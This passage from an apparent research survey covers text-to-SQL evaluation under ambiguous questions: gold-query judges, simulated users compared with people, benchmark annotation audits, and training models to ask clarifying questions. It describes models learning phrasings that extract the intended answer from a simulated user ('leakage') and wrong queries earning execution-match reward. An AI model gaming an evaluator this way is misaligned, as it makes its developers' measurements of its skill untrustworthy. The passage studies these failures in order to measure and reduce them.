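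A smaller comparison, in *AgentNLQ* (2026), had much more favourable results. A judge that saw the gold result assessed 235 queries for two BIRD databases. It rejected none of the 157 that people considered correct and accepted 4 of the 78 that they considered wrong. But these people were on the development team and were reviewing the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. If they also treated the gold result as the right answer, they and the judge could have rejected the same valid alternatives, and the comparison would have counted this as agreement.

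A developer can also hide from the judges which query is gold. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) blindly compared its system's queries with the human-written gold queries of BEAVER, an enterprise benchmark. On 114 questions with a clear answer, the gold queries averaged 8.50 out of 10 and the system's queries 7.55. On 95 open-ended questions, the system's queries averaged 9.00 and the gold queries 8.85. In direct comparisons on these open-ended questions, the judges considered the system's query adequate or better 46% of the time, so they still preferred the gold query slightly more often. The judges were language models and may have favored SQL written by another language model. In a separate test on a company's data, they agreed with experts in 83% of the cases where the experts had a clear preference, so such a bias remains possible.

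The swap test could measure the effect of the gold query more directly. A developer would run the same judge on the same pairs three times: once with the gold query labelled as correct, once with it labelled as one possible answer, and once without it. If the judge rejected 65% of valid alternatives in the first run and 20% in the last, the gold query would account for 45 percentage points of the rejection rate. The wrong-query control would show how much worse the judge is at rejecting wrong queries without the gold query.

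### How closely simulated users match people

A judge only gives a verdict, but a simulated user also decides what to reveal, when to object and whether to accept the result, so it can differ from a person in more ways. Most direct comparisons of simulated users with people come from customer service and general chat, not SQL.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests such as returns and order changes. They chose 18 retail tasks based on how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user, with three at each level from 0% to 100%. They then gave the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was GPT-4o throughout.

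The average success rate across these levels was 50% with simulated users, by construction, and 45.2% with American participants. The differences were larger at individual levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Seshadri and colleagues' calibration error, the average absolute gap between human and simulated success rates over the difficulty levels, was 15.1 points for the American participants.

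Part of that gap comes from how the tasks were selected. Five attempts give only a rough estimate, so a task that the agent would solve one time in ten will often show no successes. A task with a simulated rate of 0% also can't do worse with people. This helps explain the result for the hardest tasks, but it explains less of the 21-point drop at the 60% level.

The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks also varied with the model simulating the user, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The simulated users' calibration error was also higher for some groups of people, at 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

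In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a larger comparison of 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people in conversation, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start, cooperate too readily and change course quietly when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agent higher than people did.

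A role-playing user may accept poor work because it is too agreeable, which seems to be the opposite of the fault in simulators that correct SQL. One system can have both faults if it uses a friendly simulated user for the conversation and a strict comparison for the score. τ-bench is an example. Its reward requires the final database to match a single expected state, and Zhou and colleagues note that such a check can differ from human judgment when a task has another valid resolution.

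In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more realistic simulated user produces a better assistant. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and kept the rest of the training the same. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a model role-playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained version, which is no clear improvement. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

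On WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the role-playing one was largest in creative writing and other open-ended work, and was not significant in coding and mathematics. Suh and colleagues suggest that coding and mathematics tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. Ambiguous SQL requests don't fit either group well, because each reading has a correct answer but the choice between readings depends on the user. The coding result is therefore weak evidence that realistic simulated users are unnecessary for text-to-SQL.

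None of these experiments measures how simulated users respond to valid alternatives. In both τ-bench studies, the people also followed written instructions that set their goals, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people react when a request has several readings and nobody has told them which one to want.

The right rejection rate for a simulated user may not be zero, because a real user may want only one of the readings. Developers could set a better target by asking people to read the ambiguous request, say what they expect, and then look at both results. Some would reject the result they didn't expect, while others might find it equally useful or notice that the request was unclear. If people rejected the unexpected result 20% of the time and the simulated user rejected it 65% of the time, the simulated user would be stricter than the people it is meant to represent by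 45 percentage points.

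## Auditing and repairing a single-reference training set

The swap test needs questions with at least two recorded readings, but an ordinary training set has one gold query per question. To repair such a set, a developer first has to find the questions that have reasonable answers besides the gold query. These are hard to distinguish from annotation errors, because in both cases a good query earns no reward.

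### Separating other readings from errors

In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) used a method that a developer could copy. They ran two systems on Spider's 1,034 development questions and kept the 102 that both failed under execution match. For each of these questions, they labelled the gold query and each system's query without knowing which was which. When their labels differed, they read each other's explanations and could change their labels.

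Blind labels of this kind sort the mismatches:

| Gold query | System's query | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Two readings, or output details that the question leaves open |
| Incorrect | Correct | Error in the gold query |
| Correct | Incorrect | Error by the system |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Errors in both |

One question in the top row asks for the names of car makers with more than three models. The gold query returns short names such as "Ford", while the system's query returns "Ford Motor Company". The question doesn't specify which name the user wants.

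This method misses questions on which the systems share the annotator's habits, so a developer should also search the gold queries for risky patterns. For example, when a question asks for the youngest student, many gold queries sort the students by age and return one row, even if two students tie for youngest. Pourreza and Rafiei found that 18.2% of BIRD's training queries have a form that ties can affect. Most of these ties never occur, so this figure is not an error rate. When they rewrote 252 of BIRD's development queries, mostly to return every tied row, only about 48 gave a different result.

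Auditors also disagree about how to judge ties. Pourreza and Rafiei accept both returning one tied row and returning all of them as correct interpretations, while a later audit treats the single row as an error. Similarly, Klopfenstein and colleagues accepted counting the Behcet patients either by examination or by person, but an auditor who expects every count of people to exclude duplicates would mark the gold query wrong. A written convention like those of Hu and colleagues seems to be the best way to handle ties, because one rule can settle hundreds of questions and a developer can include it in the model's prompt.

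In BIRD, an auditor also has to read the external-knowledge field, which contains short notes that connect the question's wording to the database. One question asks what percentage of certain recipes are sodium-free, and the note defines this as sodium = 0. Without the note, a query that accepts anything below 5 might be a valid alternative, but the note makes it wrong. The notes can also be wrong. One equates grades 1 through 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten.

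### How much of the noise is ambiguity?

Three audits provide figures for Spider and BIRD, but their samples and categories differ.

| Audit | Sample | Faulty items | Ambiguous items, as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pourreza and Rafiei | 102 Spider questions that both systems failed | About 33% (gold queries only) | Not counted |
| Wretblad and colleagues | 106 BIRD questions about banking | 52 (49%) | 17 (16%) |
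| Wretblad and colleagues | 80 BIRD questions from four other databases | 27 (34%) | 4 (5%) |
| Jin and Zhu | 498 BIRD Mini-Dev questions | 263 (52.8%) | 78 (15.7%) |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions | 76 (62.8%) | 18 (14.9%) |

Pourreza and Rafiei judged 67.3% of the gold queries correct, compared with 81.6% of the queries from DIN-SQL, a system built on GPT-4. Because they chose questions that both systems had failed, these figures are weak evidence about Spider as a whole. They sorted the causes into ties, several columns that fit the same words, and false assumptions about the data. Ties were the only cause they counted across whole datasets, so their audit does not measure the overall share of ambiguity.

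Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, had two people annotate every item independently. In the banking questions, they found 23 spelling or grammar errors, 22 incorrect gold queries, 17 vague or ambiguous questions and a few other faults. Their example of an ambiguous question asks for a list of withdrawals without specifying which columns to show, which leaves the layout open, though the meaning may still be clear.

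Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used a software agent to investigate each item by running queries, and experts checked everything it flagged. They put the faults into four groups, which can overlap:

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query contradicts the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
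| The item conflicts with domain knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |

Some questions in the ambiguous group can be read with different meanings. One asks for a doctor's diagnosis, which the database records in two tables that can disagree. Others leave the output format unclear. In at least seven of the 18 Spider 2.0-Snow cases, a query had to remove quotation marks to pass, but this requirement wasn't in the question. That leaves at most 11 of the 121 questions (9%) that could be ambiguous in some other way.

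The total error rates depend on the auditors' judgment and on how thoroughly they searched. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a related paper from the same team (Jin, Choi and colleagues), reports 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow instead of 62.8%. For BIRD Mini-Dev, the company Arcwise corrected 32.3% of the items in a first pass, and the second pass brought the total to 52.8%, according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*. Experts in the second pass didn't review every item that the agent had left unflagged, so they may have missed some faults.

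A reasonable estimate is that about one in six BIRD questions is ambiguous, if unclear output counts as ambiguity. The share with two different meanings is probably smaller.

### How experts repaired 2,500 training questions

BIRD Mini-Dev is a test set, so correcting it doesn't change what a model learns. In *ReViSQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore repaired part of BIRD's training set and released the result, 2,462 items, as BIRD-Platinum. One of their reasons was that a valid query may get no reward when the question is ambiguous.

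Each item went through five stages:

1. A language model wrote a report on possible errors in the question, the external knowledge and the gold query.
2. An expert worked through a checklist before reading the report, and then drafted a correction. The checklist asks, among other things, whether the question admits a single interpretation.
3. A second expert investigated the item again with the same checklist and reviewed the draft. If the two disagreed, a third expert revised it.
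4. If a conflict remained, three experts met to settle it. They dropped the item if no correction was possible.
5. A program tested whether the corrected query returned any rows and whether its result differed from the original query's.

The experts found most of the errors. The language model's error reports were right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. The experts also had to check each other's corrections, since 16.2% of the first-round corrections failed verification and some items took four rounds. Only five items reached the meeting stage, and the experts dropped 1.5% of the items as unanswerable.

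They found errors in 61.1% of the items. They corrected 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the external-knowledge notes. None of these figures measures ambiguity. Some corrections to questions only replaced a condition that no row satisfied, and some corrections to notes fixed a contradiction with the question. For example, one question asked about "at least 200 movies" while its note required more than 200. An expert could also resolve an ambiguous question by clarifying its note without changing the question.

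### Rewriting a question to leave one reading

Jin and Zhu show a full repair of a BIRD development question that asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap.

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| The race took place in many years, and the question doesn't give one | The question now covers every year of the race |
| The answer could be the driver's name or ID | The question now asks for the ID |
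| The gold query sorts lap times as text | The query converts them to numbers first |
| No lap in the database exposes the sorting error | The database gains a lap of 11:00.365, which text sorting puts before 2:00 |

Only the missing year gives the question two meanings. The original gold query already covered all the races, so the experts kept the annotator's reading and changed the question to match. The same repair would change the film request to ask for horror films and thrillers that all have a 20 million budget. The reward would then correctly reject a query that applies the budget only to thrillers.

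Correcting only the query doesn't settle a question with several valid readings, because the person making the correction still has to choose one. Jin and Zhu ranked 16 systems on 100 questions after full correction, and compared that ranking with the rankings after correcting only the gold queries. The rank correlation was 0.59 when people corrected the queries and 0.73 when the agent did. They suggest that people followed the flawed wording, while the agent wrote queries as if someone had already clarified the question.

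Some requests have several correct answers even when their meaning is clear, and rewriting would make them less natural. Zhu and colleagues instead chose a comparison method for each item:

| Comparison | Example request | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Most questions | The same rows in any order |
| Subset | The titles of any two papers by one author | Two rows, both from the full list of that author's papers |
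| List | The top five products, in descending order | The same values in the same positions |

For the subset comparison, they change the gold query to return every paper. If the author wrote ten papers, there are 45 correct pairs, and the original method would accept only the pair the gold query happened to return. This is an easy way to accept many answers with one reference, but it works only when every correct answer is a selection from one list. The two readings of the film request don't meet that condition, because the choice of reading determines the whole result.

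### Why the gains aren't a measure of ambiguity

Zhu and colleagues trained two copies of the open model Qwen3-235B with the same method, one on the original BIRD training set and the other on BIRD-Platinum, which is about a quarter of the size. They tested both copies on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev that Jin and Zhu had built on Arcwise's work. Arcwise-Plat-Full corrects the questions, notes and gold queries, while Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the gold queries. The table's scores for the copy trained on the original data are the BIRD-Platinum scores minus the reported gains.

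| Test set | Original data | BIRD-Platinum | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL | 71.2% | 87.3% | 16.1 |
| Arcwise-Plat-Full | 77.8% | 88.8% | 11.0 |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite questions | 25.2% | 37.0% | 11.8 |

The gain on Spider 2.0-Snow was 14.0 points. These large improvements from a smaller dataset are good evidence that the repair works. But the repair changed several things at once, and many of the changes corrected plain errors rather than choices between valid readings. For example, many original gold queries count users after joining two tables, which counts a user once for every tweet. A model trained on the uncorrected data learned this error and removed such duplicates in only 5 of the 30 test problems that required it.

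Part of the gain on the Arcwise sets may also come from shared conventions, since the same team worked on both the training and test corrections. The gains on Spider 2.0 suggest this isn't the main explanation, because other people wrote those gold queries.

Jin and Zhu's test of 16 systems gives a rough idea of how much the questions matter in evaluation. After correction, 26 answers from the system CHESS changed from wrong to right. The experts had corrected only the gold query for 12 of them, and had also corrected the question or its note for the other 14. These counts don't isolate the effect of ambiguity, because correcting a question can fix other faults. To measure how ambiguity affects training, someone would have to train one model after correcting only the plain errors and another after also rewriting the ambiguous questions.

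### Wrong queries that earn the reward

Repairing the data doesn't stop execution match from accepting a wrong query that happens to return the gold result. Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happened while they trained Kimi-K2.6, another open model. They checked the rewarded queries with VeriEQL, which tests whether two queries agree on every database up to a small size, here two rows per table. Over 300 training steps, between 28.8% and 38.4% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the gold query, with an average of 32.8%. The rate didn't fall as the model improved.

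In one case, the gold query calculated a customer's average order total, while the model's query calculated the average item price. Both returned the same number because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. A reward of 1 here trains the model to treat the two calculations as interchangeable.

The new reward runs VeriEQL whenever the results match:

R = 0 if the results differ, 0.8 if they match but VeriEQL finds a difference, and 1 otherwise.

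A query keeps the full reward if VeriEQL can't process it or can't settle it in 30 seconds. The penalty is small because the checker isn't always reliable.

This check can lower the reward for valid alternatives. If the film database has no cheap horror films, the thrillers-only query returns the gold result and gets a reward of 1. VeriEQL would find that the query can differ from the gold query on other data and reduce the reward to 0.8. "False positive" here means any query that isn't equivalent to the gold query, so the 32.8% may include some valid alternatives, though probably few because experts had reviewed the questions. A developer should therefore repair ambiguous questions before adding a stricter checker.

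Zhu and colleagues also found that their model sometimes ignored the external-knowledge notes. In 8 of 33 failures, its query followed a plausible reading that the note was meant to rule out. They changed the prompt to make the model restate each note as a requirement and check the final query against it. They deducted 0.1 for each step it skipped. In a later check, only 1 of 23 failures had this cause. The program checks only that the steps appear in the response, not that they are correct.

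Together, the equivalence check and the deductions added 2.8 points on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and 3.8 on Arcwise-Plat-Full.

### What a model can't learn from repaired questions

Rewriting makes a single-answer reward fair, because the question now contains enough information to determine the answer. But it also removes the requests that could teach a model to recognize an unclear question. A model trained on BIRD-Platinum is trained on thousands of questions, and the best response to each is a single query.

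Models already have trouble noticing ambiguity. In *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark of questions about health records, models must check a proposed query and decide whether the question is answerable. Even the strongest models tested often approved a query for "Find patients with sufficient data", although nothing defines "sufficient". *SCARE* suggests that models tend to produce any SQL that seems to fit because their training doesn't combine handling vague language with writing SQL. A training set without vague questions can't correct that tendency.

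The two Arcwise sets offer a rough test of this cost, since one of them keeps the noisy questions. The Qwen model trained on the original data scored 6.5 points lower on the noisy set than on the clean one, while the model trained on BIRD-Platinum scored only 1.4 points lower. So the repaired training data didn't make the model worse at answering noisy questions, and may have made it better. The comparison isn't exact, because the sets sometimes differ in their gold queries as well as their questions.

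However, both sets accept only one gold query per question. A high score on the noisy set shows that a model often guesses the reading behind the gold query. A model that recognised the ambiguity and asked about it would get no credit, so these scores can't show whether training on rewritten questions makes a model less likely to ask.

The scores don't separate remaining errors caused by ambiguous questions from the model's own mistakes. For each question that the fully trained Kimi model got wrong, Zhu and colleagues examined the model's most frequent wrong query, which gave 64 cases across the two sets. They attributed 44 (69%) to ambiguous questions and 20 to the model.

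| Cause | Arcwise-Plat-SQL | Arcwise-Plat-Full |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 24 | 20 |
| Error by the model | 10 | 10 |

In one question, "Fresno schools" could refer to the county or the city of Fresno. The gold query uses the county, while the model used the city. In another, single-bonded molecules could be those with at least one single bond or those with only single bonds. Of the 44 ambiguous cases, 20 concern the form of the output or how to match a value, and the other 24 concern which column or group the question refers to.

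Experts had already corrected Arcwise-Plat-Full, but 20 of its cases were still classified as ambiguous. Careful rewriting evidently leaves some ambiguity, so a developer shouldn't assume that every rejected query in a repaired dataset is wrong. The classification may somewhat favor the model, because two members of the team that trained it judged which of its answers were defensible.

A developer who repairs an ambiguous question can keep the original wording too. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, annotators make clear questions ambiguous and record the piece of SQL that resolves each ambiguity. "Find elderly people", for example, comes with the condition `age > 80`. An expert who rewrites an unclear question does the reverse but ends up with the same kind of pair, the ambiguous wording and the detail that resolves it. Keeping both takes almost no extra work. The rewritten question can go into training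 with a single-answer reward, and the original can serve as an example of a request that needs clarification or more than one answer.

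## Simulated users that reveal the intended reading when asked

A developer can turn an ambiguous question, and the detail that resolves it, into a short conversation with a simulated user who knows the detail but gives it only if the model asks. Each conversation, or episode, still has a single gold query, so execution match can remain the reward. The model can now find out which reading the gold query implements.

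### Why asking makes a single gold query fair

For the film request, an episode could run like this:

1. A program draws one of the two readings at random, say that the budget applies only to thrillers, and makes its query the gold query.
2. The model sees the request and the database, and asks whether the horror films must also have a 20 million budget.
3. The simulated user replies that any horror film will do.
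4. The model writes a query and earns 1 if it returns A, B and C.

A query that returns only A and C is now wrong because it contradicts what the user said. The same query would be correct in an episode where the program drew the other reading.

This depends on the model getting an answer. Suppose the most common reading has probability q, and the simulated user gives a usable answer with probability a. For a model that writes perfect SQL, the best possible success rates are:

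without asking: q

with asking: a + (1 − a)q

If the readings split 70/30 and the user always answers, asking raises the best possible success rate from 70% to 100%. If the user never answers, or the model has no way to ask, the rate stays at 70% and the reward again penalizes reasonable guesses.

How a developer chooses the intended reading also affects whether the model learns to ask. If annotators choose the same reading 95% of the time, a model that has learned their habit gains only 5 percentage points of accuracy by asking. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, asking would raise the expected reward at a 70/30 split but lower it at 95/5. If both readings are drawn equally often, guessing is right only half the time, so the model has a strong reason to ask. But this could also teach the model to ask about readings that real users almost never intend.

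For some requests, the annotators' habits don't help. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated users, gives the example "List the students in my department". Each department yields a different valid query, and only the user knows which one applies.

### Answering only the question

A simulated user that knows the gold query can easily reveal too much. *BIRD-INTERACT* therefore has a language model first sort the question into one of three types, and the simulated user then writes a reply of the permitted type. The film questions below are illustrations.

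| Type | Example | Basis for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated ambiguity | "Does the budget apply to the horror films too?" | The piece of gold SQL that an annotator linked to this ambiguity |
| Other reasonable request | "Should the titles be in alphabetical order?" | The relevant part of the gold query, which a program finds |
| Inappropriate request | "What is the correct WHERE clause?" | None, because the simulated user refuses |

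The second type matters because annotators can't anticipate every ambiguity. Without it, a model could ask a sensible question, get a refusal, and then lose the reward for getting that detail wrong. But as in ColBench, the gold query fixes details that a real user may not care about.

*BIRD-INTERACT* tested the design on 2,100 questions that experts had sorted by type, with a language model judging the replies. On questions that the user should refuse, ordinary simulators failed up to 67.4% of the time, while the two-stage version's lowest failure rate was 2.7%. In another test, experts played the user for seven models on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with the experts had a correlation of 0.84 with their rates under the two-stage simulator and 0.61 with their rates under an ordinary one, both built on GPT-4o. Seven models are too few to support a strong conclusion from that difference.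 A simulator could also inflate every model's success rate and still produce a high correlation.

Hu and colleagues ran into the same problem with ARCS. Their first simulated user had all the resolutions in its prompt and often revealed ones that the model hadn't asked about. They switched to a two-stage simulator that first identifies the ambiguities the question concerns and then replies using only those.

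They also choose the intended reading separately for each task instance. When an ambiguity has a fixed list of readings, a program picks one at random. For an open-ended phrase such as "high transaction amount", an annotator sets the threshold and the comparison. ARCS has about three instances for each of its 101 questions, so a model's score depends less on whether it happened to get an easy reading.

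### Training a model to choose between asking and answering

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) directly train a model to choose when to ask a clarifying question, using a method called ACT. It starts from conversations in which each turn has a correct action, CLARIFY or ANSWER, and a recorded response that takes it. A strong language model then writes a second response that takes the opposite action. In the initial training pair, the recorded response is the winner and the second response is the loser.

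During training, the model also writes its own response, which replaces one of the two:

- If it takes the wrong action, it becomes the new loser.
- If it takes the right action, a simulated user answers any questions until the model gives a final answer. The exchange becomes the new winner if that answer is close enough to the recorded one, and the new loser otherwise.

The model then learns from the updated pair through DPO, the method that SWEET-RL also uses.

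If the film request is labeled CLARIFY, an immediate query is marked wrong even when it happens to match the gold query, though execution match would have accepted it. If the label is ANSWER, a clarifying question is marked wrong, however sensible it is.

For text-to-SQL, Chen and colleagues built a dataset called AmbigSQL by altering clear questions from Spider, which gave them matching clear and unclear requests with little work. They score each conversation by execution match with the gold query. Some of Spider's original questions are ambiguous, though, such as the one about the names of car makers. If AmbigSQL included such a question as a clear one, a model trained on it would learn not to ask for clarification.

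On PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text, ACT helped most when data was scarce. With 50 training examples, it scored 82.2 on choosing between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. With 250 examples, the scores were 89.6 and 86.9. These scores are macro F1, which gives both actions equal weight.

### Separating the questions from the SQL

A wrong final query doesn't show whether the model asked the wrong questions or misused the answers. A model's skill at asking questions and its skill at using the answers can differ a lot. On ARCS, gpt-6-sol wrote better SQL than GPT-5 when both knew the intended reading (74.6% against 67.5%), but did worse when they had to identify the ambiguities themselves (51.8% against 57.9%).

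Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, separate the two skills formally. They define an ambiguous verifiable task as (x, Θ, Amb, ρ, V):

| Symbol | Meaning | Film example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The request | "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" |
| Θ | The possible interpretations and their probabilities | Budget for both genres, or for thrillers only |
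| Amb | The recorded ambiguities | What "with a 20M budget" applies to |
| ρ(θ, α) | What interpretation θ decides about ambiguity α | "Only the thrillers" |
| V(θ, s) | 1 if solution s is correct under θ, and 0 otherwise | Execution match with the gold query for θ |

One model, the asker, questions the simulated user, which the paper calls the oracle, and decides when to stop. A second model, the solver, then reads the request and the conversation and writes the SQL. The oracle consists of a matcher and a responder. The matcher decides which recorded ambiguities a question addresses and credits the asker for them, although the asker never sees these credits. The responder writes the reply.

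The credits give two measures of the questions. Recall is the share of recorded ambiguities that earn credit during the conversation. Precision is the share of questions that earn credit for something new. If the asker puts three questions about the film request and one of them settles the budget, recall is 100% and precision is 33%.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues adapted five existing datasets to this format. They made two new datasets from BIRD and one from each of the others, and called the resulting set of six AmbiTab. Their main experiments use a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the asker and a larger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, as the solver. The default oracle contains no language model. It matches terms in the question against the recorded ambiguities and returns stored answers. To measure the effect of resolving everything, a script asks "Could you clarify what exactly you mean by" each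 recorded term. Success rates for five of the datasets were:

| Dataset | What the model has to find out | No questions | Asker's questions | Everything resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiTab-Bird | Details removed from BIRD questions | 26.3% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| AmbiTab-EW-Bird | BIRD's external-knowledge notes | 48.2% | 72.4% | 80.7% |
| AmbiTab-AmbiQT | Which of two similar columns to use | 33.5% | 56.3% | 73.7% |
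| AmbiTab-Ambrosia | Which reading in AMBROSIA is intended | 22.2% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact | Details that BIRD-INTERACT's annotators left out | 7.9% | 9.7% | 10.1% |

On the sixth dataset, AmbiTab-TACO, asking raised success from 23.9% to 72.8%.

On AmbiTab-Bird, the asker gained 40.4 of the 59.9 points available, or about two-thirds. Better questions could add up to 19.5 points, and the remaining failures come mostly from the solver. On AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact, better questions would hardly help, because the solver fails about 90% of the time even with every recorded ambiguity resolved. Sullutrone and colleagues report something similar in *ABISS*, where models often wrote the wrong SQL after getting a useful clarification.

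The large effect on AmbiTab-Bird comes partly from how the team selected its questions. They kept an ambiguous question only if Qwen3-8B got it wrong without clarification and right with every detail supplied. The solver is a different model, so its accuracy rates aren't exactly 0% and 100%. Because of the selection, though, these rates don't show how much clarification would help with BIRD questions in general.

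### When the simulated user gives too much away

Suppose the model asks whether to sort the films, and the simulated user replies, "No, and the budget is only for the thrillers." The model has learned the intended reading without asking about it. Ghoroghchian and colleagues call this kind of departure from a perfect user oracle leakage. If J(π; O) is the success rate of asker π with oracle O, and O* is a perfect oracle, the leakage in success is:

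Leak(π; O) = J(π; O) − J(π; O*)

A similar difference defines leakage in recall, which occurs when the matcher counts a question as addressing an ambiguity that it doesn't address. Training can make either kind of leakage worse, because a model may learn to ask whichever questions get the simulated user to reveal the intended reading.

Nobody has a perfect oracle to compare with, so the team uses the stored-answer oracle as a stand-in. They measure leakage with four tests, none of which needs a language-model judge:

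- Replace the responder with stored answers, and see how far success falls.
- Show the asker a request about a different database, and count how many of the real request's ambiguities its questions still get credit for.
- Ask about every ambiguity, and add a request for as much detail as possible, including the exact SQL.
- Alternate "Could you clarify what you want?" with "Please elaborate", and count the credits.

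The first test changes only the responder, so the matcher can still cause error. The paper proves that the test's result differs from the true leakage by at most the total variation distance between the conversations that the actual matcher and a perfect matcher would produce. The test is therefore accurate if the two matchers lead to nearly the same conversations.

Results differed widely between two language models playing the user. On AmbiTab-AmbiQT, the asker succeeded 57.7% of the time with Qwen3-14B and 69.3% with Gemma-3-27B. A developer who chose Gemma on success alone would miss that its matcher credited the asker's questions with 70.9% of the ambiguities even when the asker was shown the wrong request, compared with 9.9% for Qwen's matcher. Gemma also gave the two generic questions full credit on AmbiTab-AmbiQT and AmbiTab-Ambrosia. Ghoroghchian and colleagues caution that these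 comparisons don't show how much of the extra success came from leakage.

The stand-in may also be stricter than a person. A person asked "Could you clarify what you want?" might well explain that the budget is only for the thrillers, and the tests would count that reply as leakage. The tests measure departures from a program with stored answers, and nobody has checked that program against real users' replies.

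### Does the responder need the gold SQL?

A simulated user needs the intended reading, but it may not need the whole gold query. Ghoroghchian and colleagues ran the same conversations with and without the full gold SQL in the responder's prompt, leaving the matcher unchanged. The table shows the increase in success, in percentage points, when the prompt included the SQL. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% interval excludes zero.

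| Dataset | Asker's questions, Qwen | Asker's questions, Gemma | Requests for SQL, Qwen | Requests for SQL, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiTab-Bird | 3.2 | 7.1* | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| AmbiTab-EW-Bird | 4.0* | 3.6* | 2.8* | 4.9* |
| AmbiTab-Ambrosia | 2.9* | 7.1* | 5.0* | 10.4* |
| AmbiTab-AmbiQT | 0.8 | 1.8* | 1.2* | 1.3* |
| AmbiTab-TACO | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The largest increase, 10.4 points, came from the script that asks for the exact SQL. But the increase reached 7.1 points even with the ordinary asker, which wasn't told to extract anything. There was no detectable effect on AmbiTab-TACO. On AmbiTab-Bird, the effect was clear only for the ordinary questions with Gemma. The team didn't run this comparison on AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact.

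The two conditions ran in separate server sessions, which could account for small differences. Even so, 12 of the 20 increases are clearly above zero, and none of the results is clearly below it. A developer should therefore give the responder the resolution of the ambiguity in question and leave out the rest of the gold query. However, the simulated user can then no longer look up answers to unexpected questions, unlike the one in *BIRD-INTERACT*.

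### Rewarding the questions or the final query

The simplest way to train an asker is to reward it when the solver's final query is correct. This reward is noisy because the solver can guess the right reading after a useless question, or make an unrelated mistake after a useful one.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues instead reward the questions themselves. Their reward combines precision p and recall r for a single conversation:

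R = 2pr / (p + r)

For the film request, one question that settles the budget earns a reward of 1. If the asker asks three questions and two resolve nothing, precision falls to 1/3 and the reward to 0.5. An asker that asks nothing earns 0, even if the solver would have guessed correctly. When a request has no recorded ambiguity, the asker earns 1 for asking nothing and 0 for asking.

They trained Qwen3-8B on 537 requests from AmbiTab-Bird, using a variant of GRPO with 16 conversations per request. The results below are averages over all six datasets, with the same solver and the stored-answer oracle:

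| Training | Precision | Recall | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 68.4% | 50.4% |
| Reward for questions | 31.8% | 77.4% | 54.6% |
| Reward for correct SQL, stored-answer oracle | 29.2% | 70.7% | 51.7% |
| Reward for correct SQL, Qwen3-14B as oracle | 29.2% | 70.9% | 51.9% |

The average gain of 4.2 points depends heavily on AmbiTab-Bird, where success rose by 12.4 points on the development questions. Across the other five datasets, the average gain was about 2.5 points, and there was no gain on AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact. The team also used those development questions to monitor training, so the 12.4-point gain isn't from an independent test.

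The comparison between rewards is suggestive at best. The asker rewarded for its questions had 40 training updates. Of the two askers rewarded for correct SQL, one trained with the same oracle but had only 16 updates, and the other had 40 updates but trained with a different oracle. Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained each version only once and say that the results don't establish a general ranking.

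*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to work out what a speaker is referring to, which sometimes takes two or three questions. In one GRPO run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more. Results from a single run can be misleading, however.

The reward for questions also did not remove all the leakage. On AmbiTab-AmbiQT, with Gemma as the user, the credit for questions about the wrong request rose from 70.9% to 82.0% after training, while the stored-answer oracle's figure rose by only 3.7 points. The paper suggests that the asker, which never trained with Gemma, had still learned phrasings that Gemma credits whatever the request is.

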